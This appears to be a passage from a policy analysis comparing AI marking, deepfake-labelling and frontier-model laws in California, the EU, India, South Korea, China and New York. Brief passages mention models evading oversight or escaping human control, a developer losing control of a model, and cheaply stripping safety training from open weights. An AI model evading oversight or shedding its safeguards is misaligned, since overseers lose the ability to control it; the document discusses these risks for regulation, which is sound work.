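The public argument about SB 1000 and open models was about licences. The 2024 law already required providers to revoke the licence of anyone they knew had disabled marking. The June 2026 draft of SB 1000 kept a version of this rule. It would have required providers to make compliance a condition of the licence and to terminate an identifiable licensee's permission within 72 hours of discovering a breach.

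GitHub announced in June that it had joined Hugging Face, Mozilla and Black Forest Labs, a developer of image models, in a letter asking for changes. The companies argued that open-source licences are perpetual and irrevocable so that programmers can build on shared code without fearing that its owner will withdraw permission. They said forced revocation would contradict those licences and create uncertainty for every project that builds on the code. They preferred the approach of an EU code of practice, under which it is enough to tell later users about good practice in the documentation.

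The coalition also argued that revocation was unnecessary because the law already directly covered developers who modify and deploy AI systems. This was a strong argument, but it depended on removing the threshold. Under the 2024 law, the licence was the only way to reach a small operator who stripped the marks from a model. Once the duty applied to everyone, the state could pursue that operator directly.

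The Software Freedom Conservancy, a charity that supports free and open-source software, disagreed. Kühn (2026), in *GitHub & other LLM-gen-AI Companies Urge You to Misdirect California Legislature*, called the companies' claims misdirection and made three main points:

- The widely used generative AI systems are not open source at all, since they depend on secret software running on company servers. GitHub had not named one open-source system that the law would obstruct.
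- Permissive licences such as the MIT licence let people who redistribute software add terms of their own, so a provider could add the terms California wanted.
- The GNU General Public License (GPL), which requires modified versions to stay free, already ends when somebody breaks its terms. It also forbids distribution by anyone who cannot satisfy both the licence and their other legal obligations.

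The argument about secret servers holds for services such as ChatGPT but does not address the hobbyist's problem. Black Forest Labs, for example, has released the weights of an image model under Apache 2.0, a standard and expressly irrevocable open-source licence. The Software Freedom Conservancy's template letter for supporters, *California AI Transparency Act amendment under consideration in SB 1000*, contains the narrower claim that none of the companies releases an "end-to-end" open-source system. That may well be true, but a promise not to revoke a licence for weights binds the publisher whether or not the rest of the system is open.

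Adding terms to the licence has a similar weakness. In reply to a post by the Software Freedom Conservancy (2026), one commenter argued that a licence which restricts how people may modify software no longer meets the accepted definition of open source. The commenter added that a publisher who terminated an ordinary open-source licence over a modification would be in breach, because the licence had allowed the modification. A publisher also cannot add conditions to permission that people already have.

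Kühn's reading of the GPL is more persuasive as law, but the result would be unattractive to people who share models. If the licence and the statute conflict, the licence would stay in force and nobody would be allowed to distribute the model.

WITNESS, an organisation that helps people record and preserve video evidence of abuses, asked Becker on 17 August to keep termination. WITNESS (2026) found the Conservancy's analysis persuasive and argued that marks mostly disappear after a system leaves its developer's control. Without termination, a licensee could remove the marking step and carry on indefinitely. The public would then see some AI content with marks and some without, and learn not to trust marks.

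WITNESS called termination "the only tool available" against such a licensee, but SB 1000 would make anyone who offers the modified system to the public a provider with a full marking duty. WITNESS's description fits private use better. An advertising agency could remove the marking step, run the model in its own office and publish thousands of unmarked pictures without being a provider, because its system would not be publicly accessible.

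### The compromise

Legislators settled the dispute on 21 August, four days before the Assembly vote, by replacing compulsory termination with the procedure now in the Act. A provider who learns of a breach has 72 hours to end the licensee's permission or send a notice. A licensee who receives a notice has 96 hours to fix the system or stop using it, and to report back. The provider must refer unresolved cases to the Attorney General.

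The two periods add up to seven days if the provider uses all its time and the notice arrives immediately. The Act sets no deadline for informing the Attorney General.

This procedure resolves the conflict with irrevocable licences, because a publisher can always send a notice. Licensees keep the copyright permission, but the statute orders them to fix the system or stop using it. The coalition got most of what it wanted, although providers must still report people who ignore them. WITNESS lost compulsory termination, but licensees, including private users such as the advertising agency, still face a consequence.

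SB 1000 may have exposed licensees to heavier penalties. It deleted a special clause that let public lawyers seek an injunction and legal costs against a licensee who kept using a system after losing the licence. But the Act's general penalty of $5,000 applies to any "violator", which seems to include a licensee who ignores a notice.

The compromise usually requires little of a hobbyist who publishes weights. People usually download weights without signing a contract or giving the publisher their names, so the hobbyist will rarely know of an identifiable licensee who has broken the rules. But if someone openly publishes a version with the marking step removed, a hobbyist who notices it has three days to act and may eventually have to report a fellow hobbyist to the Attorney General.

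The compromise did not change the hosting duty or restore a threshold. GitHub had mentioned neither the duty nor a threshold when it announced the letter, although GitHub and Hugging Face both run hosting sites.

### Since September 2026

It is not yet clear how hosting sites and model publishers have responded to the final law. Hosts had three months between the signing and the start of their duty, so some may wait until January 2027 to change their rules. Small publishers had no such period. In a client alert the day after the signing, the law firm Morrison Foerster advised newly covered businesses to take note, but few hobbyists read such alerts.

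A publisher can add a marking step or delete a model without telling anyone, so a lack of announcements would not prove that nothing had happened. Comparing the image models available to Californians before and after 1 January, and checking how many add a mark by default, would give better evidence.

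## Labels triggered by how real the output looks: the EU, India and South Korea

California requires anyone who offers the public an image generator to mark its pictures, even when nobody could mistake them for photographs. The European Union has a similar marking duty for all providers, and also requires visible labels on content that looks real. India and South Korea also use realism as a trigger. A realism trigger spares people who make obvious fantasies, but someone has to decide which outputs look real.

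### Two duties in Article 50

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act gives providers and deployers different duties. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and supplies it under its own name. If the system generates images, video, audio or text, the provider must mark the output in a form that software can read and make sure that people can detect the mark. This duty applies to all providers, including tiny firms and those offering free services, and covers cartoons as well as fake photographs.

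Deployers, meaning those who use an AI system in their professional activity, must tell the audience when an image, video or recording is a deepfake, using a label people can see or hear without special software. They must also label AI-written text that informs the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and somebody takes editorial responsibility.

Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), a person who makes a deepfake for a personal Christmas card does not have to label it, but the provider of the software must still mark it. The Commission also exempts individuals who spread deepfakes on social media in a personal capacity. A prankster with a large following could therefore post a deepfake without a label, even if it deceives far more people than a bakery's advertisement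 that needs one. If the prankster regularly earns money this way, the exemption does not apply, because the Commission counts the activity as professional.

### What counts as a deepfake

The AI Act's definition has three parts:

- The material must be "AI-generated or manipulated image, audio or video content".
- It must resemble "existing persons, objects, places, entities or events".
- A further condition is that it "would falsely appear to a person to be authentic or truthful".

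The European Commission's guidelines read "existing" broadly, to include anything that could plausibly exist. The law firm Reed Smith (2026) gives the example of a photorealistic portrait of an invented person, which the definition would then cover. Dragons, or elephants driving cars, are outside the definition on any reading. The broad reading suits the aim of preventing deception, but it stretches the ordinary meaning of "existing". The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the point.

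A photorealistic picture is more likely to count as a deepfake, but the deployer must also consider the message, the setting and what the audience expects. The deployer's intentions are irrelevant. The Commission thinks, for example, that AI-generated backgrounds in a feature film are unlikely to mislead viewers, whereas an AI-generated or digitally de-aged actor probably would.

The deployer also has to consider who is likely to see the content. If the audience is likely to include children or elderly people, the content may need a label even if it would fool only them. A small business that posts a video on a public website therefore has to consider its least experienced viewers, but not people who see the video only because a stranger passed it on.

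### Art, satire and editing

Artists and satirists must still disclose deepfakes, but their duty is lighter. If a deepfake is part of an "evidently artistic, creative, satirical, fictional or analogous work", the deployer must disclose it in a way that "does not hamper the display or enjoyment of the work". For example, the notice can appear in a film's credits or on a gallery ticket.

The European Commission interprets this exception strictly. An altered picture that clearly mocks a politician's decisions qualifies, but a picture of celebrities doing something they never did does not qualify if it has no satirical or fictional purpose. The ordinary labelling rule applies to works that both inform and entertain. Advertisements qualify for reduced labelling only in specific situations, so advertisers will find it hard to rely on.

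Under the exception for editing, providers need not mark output where the system only assists with standard editing or does not substantially alter what the user supplied. The Commission's examples of exempt edits include correcting grammar, translating text, removing red-eye and reducing noise. Providers must mark output when the system summarises a text, replaces a face or removes a person in a way that changes a picture's meaning. An editing tool that can do both kinds of work has to distinguish between them, so even the EU's universal duty involves some judgment about individual outputs.

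A third exception, for systems that the law authorises for investigating crime, applies to both marking and labelling.

### What the Code of Practice asks of providers

The AI Act does not specify how to mark content, but the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), published on 10 June, does so for companies that choose to sign it. Signatories normally have to add both digitally signed metadata and a watermark that people cannot perceive to images, audio and video. They need both because no single method currently meets all of the Act's requirements that marking be effective, reliable, robust and interoperable.

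Whether marking is cheap depends on which marks are required. In California, a small provider can argue that metadata alone is enough. A signatory to the EU code must use both metadata and a watermark that survives screenshots and compression, and must test both before release. Plain text needs only a watermark, and texts shorter than 200 tokens (roughly 150 English words) need neither.

Signatories must also offer a free detection tool. By 2 February 2027, they must make their watermark detectors work with those of other providers, for instance through a shared service.

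The Code lets small firms use marks and detectors built by a model developer or a specialist company, and rely on that company's test results. Their paperwork and staff training can be proportionate to their size. A provider with fewer than one million monthly users may charge people who make very heavy use of its detector, if running the detector is expensive. California used the same number to decide who had to mark anything at all, but in the EU it affects only who pays for detection. Journalists, researchers and public authorities get free access to the detector whatever the provider's size.

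Firms that do not sign the Code can comply in other ways, but this may take more paperwork. The European Commission expects them to compare their own methods with the Code and warns that regulators may ask them for more information. Around 190 organisations had signed by the end of July, according to CADE's *EU transparency code for AI-generated content signed by 190 signatories* (2026).

Neither the Code nor the guidelines contain an estimate of the cost of marking or labelling, although Article 50 requires providers to consider "the costs of implementation" when they choose a method. The Commission accepts cost as a reason for weaker marks, or none, only in narrow cases, such as a car navigation system whose output cannot leave the car. It also says that technical feasibility does not depend on the resources of the individual provider. A small firm can therefore argue that a method costs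 too much for the benefit it brings, but not that it is unfeasible merely because the firm is small.

### Open models, dates and fines

Article 50 does not exempt open-source AI systems. But the European Commission distinguishes complete systems from components, and it counts a model published for others to build into a system as a component. The model's publisher has no marking duty, although the Commission encourages publishers to build marking in. The duty falls on whoever turns the model into a working image generator and offers it to others. The hobbyist who uploads modified weights for botanical drawings would therefore probably be outside the EU duty, though California's would very probably apply.

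Signatories of the Code must normally prohibit users from removing metadata marks, but publishers of open-source software need only advise against it, the approach GitHub and its allies wanted in California.

Article 50 began to apply on 2 August 2026. An amending law that took effect on 27 July gave providers of systems already on the market until 2 December to start marking output, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026). Deployers had to start labelling on 2 August, but they do not have to label deepfakes made before that date. The amending law gave high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, a much longer delay.

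Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher for large companies and whichever is lower for small and medium-sized ones. A firm with a turnover of €200,000 therefore risks a fine of at most €6,000. California's penalty of $5,000 a day would exceed that on the second day. A universal duty is much easier to defend when smaller businesses face smaller penalties.

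### India: people and events that seem real

India's government amended its rules for online intermediaries, the companies that carry other people's content, on 10 February 2026. The changes took effect ten days later (Hogan Lovells, *India introduces mandatory labelling for AI and 3-hour takedown for illegal content*, 2026). European companies had two years between the AI Act's entry into force and the date Article 50 began to apply.

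The Indian rules apply to "synthetically generated information". Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026) defines this as audio or visual material created or altered by computer so that it "appears to be real, authentic or true". The material must also portray an individual or event in a way that people are likely to perceive as "indistinguishable from a natural person or real-world event". The definition therefore excludes text alone and, on its wording, a realistic picture of an empty room.

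Commentators disagree about whether the final version is broader or narrower than the draft. *Regulating Artificially Generated Media* describes the definition as significantly expanded. Mondaq's *MeitY notifies the IT Amendment Rules 2026* describes a narrower scope, because the ministry responsible (MeitY) excluded routine good-faith work. Lexplosion's *MeitY notifies Information Technology (Intermediary Guidelines and Digital Media Ethics Code) Amendment* lists the exclusions as editing, formatting, enhancement and changes for accessibility. These exclusions matter more to a small company that retouches photographs than the length of the main definition does.

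In India, intermediaries that offer tools for making synthetic content must label it, whatever their size. Only social media companies with more than five million registered users in the country must ask uploaders whether their content is synthetic and verify the answers by technical means. This threshold is sensible in terms of cost, because checking strangers' uploads is much harder than labelling the output of one's own tool. The largest platforms still have a difficult task, because they must judge both whether a computer made something and whether it looks real.

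### South Korea: difficult to distinguish from reality

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, places a general duty on businesses that provide generative AI to indicate that its output comes from AI. A second duty applies when they provide artificial sound, images or video that are "difficult to distinguish from reality", as English translations put it. They must then tell users that the material is AI-generated, in a way users can clearly recognise. As in the EU, artistic works may carry the notice in a form that does not spoil them.

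Neither duty depends on a company's size. The Act's rules use revenue and user numbers to decide which foreign companies must appoint a representative in South Korea, but a small Korean start-up has the same labelling duties as a large company. The government promised at least a year without fines, so there is little enforcement yet to show how officials will apply the test.

The South Korean test is shorter than the others and in some ways broader. It isn't limited to people and events, as India's is, or to content that would mislead someone, as the EU's is. It applies to businesses that supply AI products and services, not to people who only use them. An image service therefore has to judge its output without knowing where a customer will publish it.

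### China: labels without a realism test

China's labelling measures, in force since 1 September 2025, avoid most of these judgments. Providers must put a hidden label in the metadata of the files their services generate, giving the provider's name or code and a reference number for the content. This requirement covers cartoons as well as fake news photographs, and it has no threshold for small providers.

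Whether a service needs visible or audible labels depends on what kind of service it is. An earlier regulation lists services that could confuse the public, including those that imitate voices, alter faces or write text in a person's place. The list ends with a general entry for other services that generate or significantly alter content. Regulators considered the risk of confusion when they wrote the list, and a provider can check its service against it once.

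China assigns much of the remaining work to platforms. A platform that distributes content must look for hidden labels and tell viewers when it finds one. If it finds no label but detects other signs of AI, it must mark the content as suspected synthetic. The platform is judging the content's origin rather than its realism, but it can still be wrong. A photographer whose real picture is marked this way has to persuade the platform to remove the warning.

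### Four hard cases

The following table applies the marking duty and the realism tests to four cases. The answers for India and South Korea are based on the wording of their rules, since neither country has many recorded decisions.

| Case | EU hidden mark | EU deepfake label | India | South Korea's realism test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An AI-generated cartoon | Yes | No | No | No |
| A photorealistic image of a product | Yes | Yes, if it misleads people about the product | Probably not, if it shows no person or event | Yes |
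| A cloned voice used by someone who cannot speak | No | Not in private life; unclear at work | Unclear | Probably yes |
| A real photograph with dust spots removed | No | No | No | Probably not |

A cartoon clearly does not look real, so it does not meet any of the realism tests. An illustrator in the EU can therefore publish AI-generated cartoons without labels, although the software must still mark them. In South Korea, the business that provides the tool still has a general duty to indicate that the output is AI-generated.

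The **product image** is harder because whether it needs a label depends on the product it advertises. The European Commission would not require a label for a real car in front of an AI-generated landscape if the advertisement does not mislead people about the car. An AI-generated image that makes a product look better than it is would be a deepfake. A shopkeeper has to compare the picture with the goods, which no software supplier can do for them. If the manufacturer later changes the fabric or colour, a picture that was accurate may need a label.

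Realism has a weakness as a trigger when it is applied to cloned voices, because a more natural-sounding speech aid is better for its user but also more likely to meet the test. The Commission avoids this problem for marking by exempting assistive tools that only turn a disabled person's own input into speech. It generally requires a mark on realistic speech in a specific person's voice, so the law can treat two identical recordings differently depending on who typed the words.

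The labelling duty is less clear. A private conversation is outside the deployer's duty, but someone might also use the voice to give paid lectures. The words would be the lecturer's own, which suggests that nobody is being deceived, but the audience might believe it was hearing natural speech, and the Commission's idea of authenticity includes how content came into being. If the recording of a lecture is a deepfake, the Code requires an audible disclaimer at the beginning. India's accessibility exclusion may help, but it is uncertain whether it covers speech generated from typed words.

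A **retouched photograph** is a simple case when the changes are small, but removing a passer-by is harder. The Commission mentions this as an edit that may be too minor to create a deepfake, but it also requires a hidden mark when removing a person changes a picture's meaning. Removing a passer-by hardly matters in a holiday photograph but could seriously mislead viewers in a news picture of a demonstration.

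California's list of minor modifications, which CalMatters prints in full, requires less interpretation. A developer can check each software function against the list before release. The drawback is that the list applies regardless of whether an edit changes what an image means. Somebody can crop a weapon out of a photograph without triggering the duty, but using an AI tool to remove a speck of dust may trigger it because dust removal is not on the list.

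### California's abandoned test for video games

California also considered a realism test for video games, which its marking law exempts. An early version of SB 1000 would have limited the exemption to games "incapable of producing highly realistic videos or images", according to a California Legislature analysis. Images would have counted as highly realistic if "a reasonable person could confuse" them with reality.

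That test concerned what a game could do, so a studio could have assessed each game once instead of examining every image. But a game might have lost its exemption because of one convincing scene. A studio making a football game with lifelike players would have had to show that none of its replays could pass for a broadcast, and check again after improving the graphics. The test also relied on the judgment of a reasonable person, while the EU considers the foreseeable audience, which may include small children.

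Assembly committee staff reported that Becker removed the wording in June 2026, and the final act exempts video games however realistic they look. A game with lifelike human characters can therefore be exempt, while the maker of a public tool for animated fantasy films has to mark the tool's output if marking is feasible.

The EU has no general exemption for games. The European Commission does not treat fictitious forests and castles in a game as deepfakes, and it allows lighter labelling for realistic simulations of real people. Images that a game generates in real time and does not store may also go unmarked if marking is not technically feasible and players know the images are AI-generated. These rules depend on more of the relevant facts than California's exemption does, but a studio needs more legal advice to use them.

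### Who pays for judging realism

The EU's rules place the burden of compliance on the deployer. The deployer knows where the content will appear and who is likely to see it, so it can judge better than the provider, but it is often the smaller business. A freelance designer using an image generator built by one of the world's largest companies may still have to decide alone whether each picture is a deepfake.

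Suppose a design studio publishes 2,000 AI-generated images a year and spends three minutes deciding whether each needs a label. That takes 100 hours, or €4,000 at €40 an hour, not including the time spent adding labels. The cost grows with the number of images, and difficult cases may need a lawyer. A cautious studio has good reason to label everything instead, since Article 50 penalises missing labels but not unnecessary ones, though its customers may dislike seeing a label on every image.

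For hidden marks, a realism test would make even less sense. Once a provider whose system generates 100,000 images a day had built a marking step, it could mark every image at almost no extra cost. If the law required marks only on realistic images, the provider would need a program to recognise realism as well as the marking step. If that program were wrong 2% of the time, it would misjudge 2,000 images a day. The provider also could not see the setting and audience that the EU's definition depends on.

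The case for a realism trigger is stronger for visible labels than for hidden marks, because a visible label can spoil a picture or interrupt a recording, and it tells viewers almost nothing on an obvious cartoon. The EU therefore has a reasonable basis for requiring hidden marks on all AI output but visible labels only on deepfakes.

Even so, learning the test takes the same effort however many images someone makes. A freelancer who makes ten realistic images a year has the same 50 pages of Commission guidelines to read as a large advertising agency.

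## Frontier-model laws: compute, revenue and spending as triggers

Laws on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models, apply only to developers who have used an enormous amount of computing power to train a model. Almost everyone else, including freelancers and hobbyists, can tell without reading these laws that they are exempt. The duties are much heavier than marking an image, because they concern weapons, cyberattacks and AI systems that escape human control. Legislators have argued mainly about how to identify the few companies that should bear them.

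### How compute became the trigger

Training adjusts a model's parameters as the model processes data, and developers can predict how much arithmetic this takes. A common rule of thumb is six operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word) of training data. Training a model with one trillion parameters on 17 trillion tokens would therefore take about 1.02 × 10^26 operations.

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations. The provider must notify the European Commission but may argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold as posing systemic risk. Providers of models with systemic risk must test them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Act sets no minimum revenue for these duties.

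American states have settled on a threshold ten times higher, 10^26 operations. The figure comes from SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that would have required developers to write safety plans and take reasonable care to prevent disasters. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in the Carnegie Endowment paper *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, note that no research had found models above that threshold especially likely to cause a catastrophe. Supporters chose it as a rough way to cover the generation of models after GPT-4. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, Newsom vetoed the bill and convened the working group that produced Bommasani and colleagues' report. SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 all kept the figure.

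Compute appealed to legislators as a proxy for both a model's danger and its developer's wealth. Models had become more capable largely because developers used more compute, and compute is expensive. If a chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and costs $2 an hour to rent, a training run of 10^25 operations costs about $14 million. A run of 10^26 operations takes about 69 million chip-hours and costs about $139 million, and a developer that can spend that much can also afford a compliance officer.

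### How many models are above each line

Epoch AI had identified more than 30 models above the EU's threshold by June 2025. By May 2026, it had identified only three above the American threshold, which is probably an undercount. *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, a client alert from the law firm Crowell & Moring, puts that number at "only a handful" but cites projections of about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

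A regulator's workload depends more on the number of firms than on the number of models, and the number of firms should grow more slowly because a large developer releases several models. Ball and Ramakrishnan counted five to ten American firms at the frontier in 2025. If 25 firms released 200 models, an agency could still know each firm individually, but it would have to divide its few experts among many models no longer at the frontier. This is Ball and Ramakrishnan's main worry about a fixed threshold.

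### Why compute has become a weaker measure

Perhaps the most common objection to SB 1047's trigger was that the price of compute was falling. If the price fell to a tenth of the figure above, a training run of 10^26 operations would cost $14 million, and companies of ordinary size could reach the threshold.

Training compute has also become a less reliable guide to capability. In September 2024, the month of the veto, OpenAI released o1, a model that works through a problem at length before answering. It did better than other leading models in mathematics and coding, but the gain did not come from training a much larger model than GPT-4. A smaller version, o1-mini, also outperformed many leading models in both subjects, and Ball and Ramakrishnan think SB 1047 would almost certainly not have covered it. The capability of such models depends partly on inference compute, the arithmetic performed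 each time someone uses the model. A user with more money can run the same model for longer, or run hundreds of copies on parts of one task, without changing the amount of compute used to train it.

Distillation is another way to get more ability from less training. A developer uses a large model, or the text it produces, to train a smaller one with similar abilities. The RAISE bill that the New York State Legislature passed in 2025 defined this technique, but SB 53, which supplied the definitions for New York's final law, does not mention it.

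Under SB 53, according to the text published by AGORA, a model's compute total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by reward) or other material modification by the developer. A developer that trains a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and later uses another 2 × 10^25 to improve it therefore crosses the threshold. Counting later training matters more than it once did because such training used to take about 1% of the total, but by 2025 industry observers put it at 10% to 20%, according to Ball and Ramakrishnan.

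A start-up that downloads someone else's frontier model and slightly modifies it is probably outside SB 53, because the law defines a frontier developer as a person who has used, or intends to use, that much compute. The hobbyist with the botanical drawings would have had no duties under such a rule. But someone could also cheaply remove the safety training from an open-weight frontier model and distribute the result without becoming a frontier developer.

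Other counting questions have no clear answer. Suppose a developer plans a run of 9 × 10^25 operations, but a fault two-thirds of the way through forces a restart from a copy saved at the halfway point. The developer repeats 1.5 × 10^25 operations and finishes with a total of 1.05 × 10^26. SB 53 does not specify whether the repeated operations count. It also does not specify whether to count the compute used to generate synthetic data, meaning training material that another model produces. The AI Act's recitals include that compute, so the same model can have a higher official total in the EU than in California.

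Ball and Ramakrishnan also raise the harder question of whether a model below the threshold should count if a model above the threshold discovered its design. They accept that lawmakers could answer all these questions, but they expect states to answer them differently and developers to arrange their training to stay just under the threshold. Regulators would then have to audit the arithmetic, which costs both sides money without making any model safer.

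A compute threshold still identifies the right companies if most efficient models come from companies that also train very large ones. But SB 53's duties mainly concern a developer's frontier models, so a capable small model from the same company needs no transparency report, and the state only encourages developers to report incidents involving it. The whistleblower rules are broader and protect safety staff at a frontier developer who report a catastrophic danger from any of its foundation models, including those trained with less than 10^26 operations.

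### From training cost to revenue

To address the objection about falling prices, SB 1047 also required that a covered model cost at least $100 million in compute to train. At the illustrative price above, a model of 10^26 operations costs $139 million, so the compute threshold determines which models are covered. After a price fall of 28%, the cost condition would determine coverage instead, and at half the price a model would need 1.44 × 10^26 operations to reach $100 million. The condition would have kept small companies exempt as training became cheaper, but cheaper compute does not make a model that can help someone build a weapon any safer.

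New York's 2025 bill used a $100 million threshold to define both "frontier model" and "large developer". A frontier model had to exceed both 10^26 operations and $100 million in compute costs, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. A large developer had to have trained at least one frontier model and spent more than $100 million in total on compute for training such models. A developer that had trained a frontier model would usually have spent that much already, so the spending test added little. Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53* describes the $100 million as annual spending, but the bill's wording was "in aggregate" and did not mention a year.

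Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated amendments that brought the law close to California's. She signed them on 27 March 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the client alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The law now defines large developers as those with annual revenue above $500 million. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) still lists the $100 million compute condition for New York, which seems to be out of date. Gluck's *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* found that the two laws have the same scope, except that New York's exempts universities and covers only models developed, deployed or operated in the state.

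The amendments also removed a ban on deploying models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones. But New York imposed some basic duties on every frontier developer, including those that had spent less than $100 million. The heavier duties now depend on a company's revenue, and the lighter ones only on its compute.

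Revenue is a practical trigger because companies already calculate it and auditors check it. SB 53 adds together the revenue of all companies under common control, so a developer cannot avoid the threshold by putting its laboratory in a subsidiary. The law counts revenue from any source, so a car maker that trained a frontier model would be a large frontier developer because of its car sales. This makes sense if the aim is to find companies that can pay. However, money from investors does not count, and AI laboratories often rely on it for years.

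### What SB 53 requires of each tier

| Subject | Every frontier developer | Additional duties of large frontier developers |
|---|---|---|
| New models | Publish a transparency report with seven basic facts | Add summaries of risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators |
| Safety planning | None | Write, publish and follow a safety framework, and review it every year |
| Internal use of models | None | Send the state summaries of risk assessments, normally every three months |
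| Incidents | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | None |
| Public statements | Make no materially misleading statement about catastrophic risk | Make none about compliance with the framework |
| Employees who raise concerns | Do not retaliate, and tell safety staff about their rights | Run an anonymous reporting channel with monthly updates |
| Civil penalty in the Act | None | Up to $1 million per violation |

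The cheaper duties are mostly the ones that apply more widely. The seven facts in the basic report are the developer's website, a way to contact it, the release date, the languages, the types of output, the intended uses and any general restrictions on use. Gluck's comparison also lists summaries of risk assessments among every frontier developer's duties, but the statute requires these summaries only from large developers.

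If the basic report takes 40 hours at $100 an hour, it costs $4,000, or 0.003% of the $139 million training run. Senator Becker's comparison with development costs works here because every frontier developer spends heavily on compute, but it fails for a hobbyist who adapts a model for $200.

The framework must cover ten subjects, including how the company decides whether a model has dangerous capabilities, how it protects unreleased weights, and how it handles the risk that a model used internally will evade oversight. The company must follow the framework, and if it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and justify the change. Published estimates of what this costs are scarce. If the work took five people at $300,000 each, it would cost $1.5 million a year, which is 0.3% of revenue for a company just above the $500 million line and 15% for a developer with revenue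 of $10 million. Large developers had already published voluntary frameworks before the law required them, so the law probably adds less than the full cost for them.

Incident reporting fits the pattern less neatly. A company has nothing to report in a year without incidents, but if it may have to notify the authorities within 24 hours, it still needs someone available to do it. Because the deadline starts when the developer discovers the incident, a company that monitors its models poorly will have fewer incidents to report, which gives a small developer little reason to spend more on monitoring. Only large developers must have an anonymous reporting channel, even though one is fairly cheap to set up, but anonymity is hard to provide in a safety team of three.

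The Act's civil penalties apply only to large frontier developers. A company with revenue of $400 million and a model trained on 10^26 operations must report an incident in which it lost control of the model and someone died, but it faces no civil penalty under the Act if it fails to do so. A hobbyist who publishes an unmarked image generator faces $5,000 a day. Other California laws may offer a way to punish the company, and employees can sue over retaliation, but legislators gave their weakest enforcement to a group that can cause far more harm than the hobbyist.

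### Counting the company's spending instead

Ball and Ramakrishnan want lawmakers to base coverage on the company rather than the model. Their sample definition covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. Only work meant to produce broadly capable models that can match or exceed typical human reasoning counts toward the total. The $1 billion threshold is only an example, and lawmakers could count spending on compute alone.

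They compare AI with finance. A drug does not usually become more dangerous after it leaves the factory, so regulators can approve it as a product. A bank's products can become risky overnight if the bank itself is badly run, so regulators supervise the bank. Ball and Ramakrishnan think AI developers are more like banks, and give examples of dangers that no property of a model would reveal:

- A foreign government steals the design of a powerful training method because the company guarded it badly.
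- An employee sabotages the systems that the company relies on for safety.
- Two models that are each fairly harmless become dangerous when the company uses them together.

A company-wide trigger also avoids arguments about when a modified model counts as a new one. The developer could report regularly on any new abilities it had found, and separately before any decision likely to increase them substantially.

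One objection is that developers could split their spending among several companies. Ball and Ramakrishnan answer that courts and regulators already know how to treat connected companies as one, and that the split would be obvious in such a small industry. This is persuasive about corporate structure, but deciding which spending counts looks harder. The same engineers and chips may both serve customers and train models, and the definition depends on the research's purpose. Outsiders would also have difficulty checking a private company's total. None of this matters for a company spending $5 billion, but one spending close to $1 billion would have much the same opportunity to adjust its figures as it has with compute.

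Ball and Ramakrishnan take more seriously the objection that dangerous abilities may spread to companies well behind the frontier. A law that covers only the biggest spenders would then miss many of the models that could help someone make a biological weapon. They concede they have no very good answer. They think the biggest developers would still need rules of their own, and that society would have to invest heavily in defences.

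They also describe a compromise, in which a compute threshold identifies the company and the duties then cover its conduct more generally. SB 53, which Newsom signed less than three months after their paper appeared, partly fits this description, since its framework covers internal governance and security. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) would cover developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Because 10^25 is a low threshold, the financial conditions, more than the compute condition, would exempt smaller companies. Anthropic has a stake in the outcome, since such a law would regulate it, but its proposal would bring in large rivals whose models fall between 10^25 and 10^26 operations, as well as laboratories that spend heavily before they earn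 anything.

### Three hard cases

The differences are easiest to see with invented examples.

- **The laboratory** has investors but almost no customers. It trained a model with 2 × 10^26 operations, spends $1.2 billion a year on research and has revenue of $10 million.
- **The rich firm** earns billions from AI and spends $2 billion a year on AI research. Its best model is efficient and took 8 × 10^25 operations.
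- **The university** is private and has revenue of $2 billion, mainly from tuition and a hospital. Its researchers trained a model with 1.5 × 10^26 operations and earn nothing from it.

| Trigger | Laboratory | Rich firm | University |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Covered if it supplies the model in the EU | Covered if it supplies the model in the EU | Exempt if the model is solely for research |
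| SB 53 | Basic duties | Not covered | Full duties |
| RAISE Act, 2025 bill | Full duties | Not covered | Exempt for academic research |
| RAISE Act, final | Basic duties | Not covered | Exempt for academic research |
| Ball and Ramakrishnan's example | Covered | Covered | Not covered |
| Anthropic's proposal | Covered | Covered | Not covered |

The laboratory has even fewer duties in California than the table suggests. A developer owes a transparency report only when it deploys a model, which means making it available to a third party for use or modification. If the laboratory uses its model only to speed up its own research, it owes no report. It must still report incidents, avoid misleading statements and respect its employees' rights. It need not assess the dangers of internal use or send the state a summary, though a laboratory that spends $1.2 billion a year could easily afford to do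 both.

SB 53 requires the Department of Technology to consider each year whether the definition of a large frontier developer captures "well-resourced frontier developers". The department could recommend counting research spending or money from investors as well as revenue, but the legislature would have to change the law.

A rich firm with better training methods can fall below the American compute threshold if it matches a rival's model with a fifth less compute. The rival may stay above the threshold, although the two models pose the same danger. A spending trigger avoids this result. It also removes any regulatory reward for efficiency, but that may be a small loss, since companies already have ample commercial reasons to train models cheaply.

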